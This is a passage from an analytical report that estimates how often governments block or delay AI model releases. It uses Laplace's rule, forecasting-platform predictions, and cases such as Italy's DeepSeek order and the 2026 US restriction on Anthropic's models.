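Six years is too short a record to estimate the yearly rate precisely. Under the rule's assumptions, if one event occurred in six years, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 5 and 52 percent. Even if none occurred, there is a 5 percent chance that it is above 35 percent. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Some statisticians prefer to add half an event and half a non-event to the record instead of one of each, which lowers the estimate from 25 to 21 percent with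 one event and from 12.5 to 7 percent with none.

The cases were also not independent. The Garante issued both its orders within eight weeks, and the second probably made Google more willing to postpone Bard. The three events in five months may have had a single cause, one regulator's new attention to chatbots, so counting them separately could exaggerate the rate. Counting years instead of cases avoids this problem but loses information.

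The probability was also not constant, because regulators had few widely used chatbots to act against in the first four of the six years. If the count starts in 2023, one of the two years had an order that took a chatbot offline, and Laplace's estimate doubles from 2/8 to 2/4. The shorter period resembles later conditions more closely, which is a good reason to use it, but two years can hardly support any estimate.

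The hardest problem is deterrence, because a company that expects a block may not try to release its model. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* describes Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models as a way to avoid charges, bans or fines under privacy law. If regulators would have stopped ten launches in a year, but companies foresaw this and withheld nine of the products, the record would show one block. A low count can therefore mean either that the law hardly restrains companies or that it restrains them very effectively.

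Some requests also stay private. The DPC never named the four projects that companies postponed or revised under its supervision in 2023, and some of them besides Bard could have involved AI. GovAI's 56 delays include some caused by private requests, but also some that came from excessive caution or commercial motives, or were attributed to the wrong cause.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters estimated the same kind of risk before the events of 2026. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, hosted the question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023), which had a deadline of the end of 2025. In late October 2025, 119 forecasters put the chance at 18 percent. That seems high with two months left, but some forecasters may have been unsure whether the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule counted.

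The answers depended heavily on the wording, as the historical rates do. A related question asked whether the United States would restrict transfers of trained models before 2026. Its 17 forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that the government would deny transfers to some organisations or people, but a 1 percent chance that it would deny them to 100 or more countries.

The Metaculus question *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) was the closest to what later happened. With about two months left, 93 forecasters put the chance at 1.9 percent, or roughly 10 percent a year if the risk is constant. They were therefore much less dismissive than 1.9 percent first suggests. Their annual rate is close to the 1/8 that Laplace's rule gives for a formal order before release, although the two estimates concern different events.

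The American research organisation RAND runs a similar platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its question *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls on advanced chips, model weights and remote access to computing power that would take effect between May and December 2025. The final forecast was 5 percent, and no such controls followed. The question excluded measures aimed at a single country or organisation, so the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would not have counted even if the department had sent it in 2025.

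These forecasters were mostly asked about general rules, which were not adopted. Instead, less than six months after the Metaculus deadlines, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of two models from one company. This shows that a low probability for a short period is little guide to the following year, though one such event does not prove that 1.9 percent was too low for the final weeks of 2025.

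### The rates tested against 2025 and 2026

The historical rate of orders that take a chatbot offline predicted 2025 and 2026 poorly. Italy restricted DeepSeek in January 2025, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. Laplace's rule would have given such an order a 2/8 chance in 2025 and, after the DeepSeek order, a 3/9 chance in 2026, which makes the chance of orders in both years about 8 percent. Starting the count in 2023 would have raised that to 2/4 × 3/5, or 30 percent. The shorter record predicted better, probably because the years before 2023 were weak evidence about a world in which hundreds of millions of people used chatbots.

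With both years added, three years out of eight had such an order, and Laplace's estimate rises from 2/8 to 4/10. A yearly count gives the orders equal weight, although their effects were very different. Users everywhere lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that order ended within three weeks (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Italy's order against DeepSeek covered one country but lasted more than a year.

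The rate for formal orders before a first release held up better. No such order is publicly known for 2025 or for 2026 up to early December, so the yearly estimate falls from 1/8 to 1/10. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released its two models on a Tuesday. The department's letter arrived that Friday, too late to count. If the department had sent it four days earlier, on the Monday, the estimate would have doubled to 2/10.

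Government requests that delayed a launch occurred in one of the six years up to 2024 and in one of the two years after. The later case was the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also attributed to a government request. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first leading American model to go through a government access process before release.

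Whether the government intervened before or after the release of GPT-5.6 depends on whether the limited preview counts as a release. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a given group of users can run it. This would prevent many disputes about timing. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. A government order on 20 July would have come after hosted access started but before the weights were published.

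Company delays in Europe became rarer while government orders became more common. GovAI saw no delays among public releases in the first five months of 2026. At the average pace of its dataset, the four companies would have published about 20 models in that time. If each had an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late or not at all, the chance of seeing no delays would be only about one in ten. This supports GovAI's view that such delays had become rarer, although companies were also offering some models only to selected organisations.

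GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access to AI models than European regulation. A forecast based only on the GDPR cases would have missed this change, because it was the US government that made Anthropic's models unavailable in Europe.
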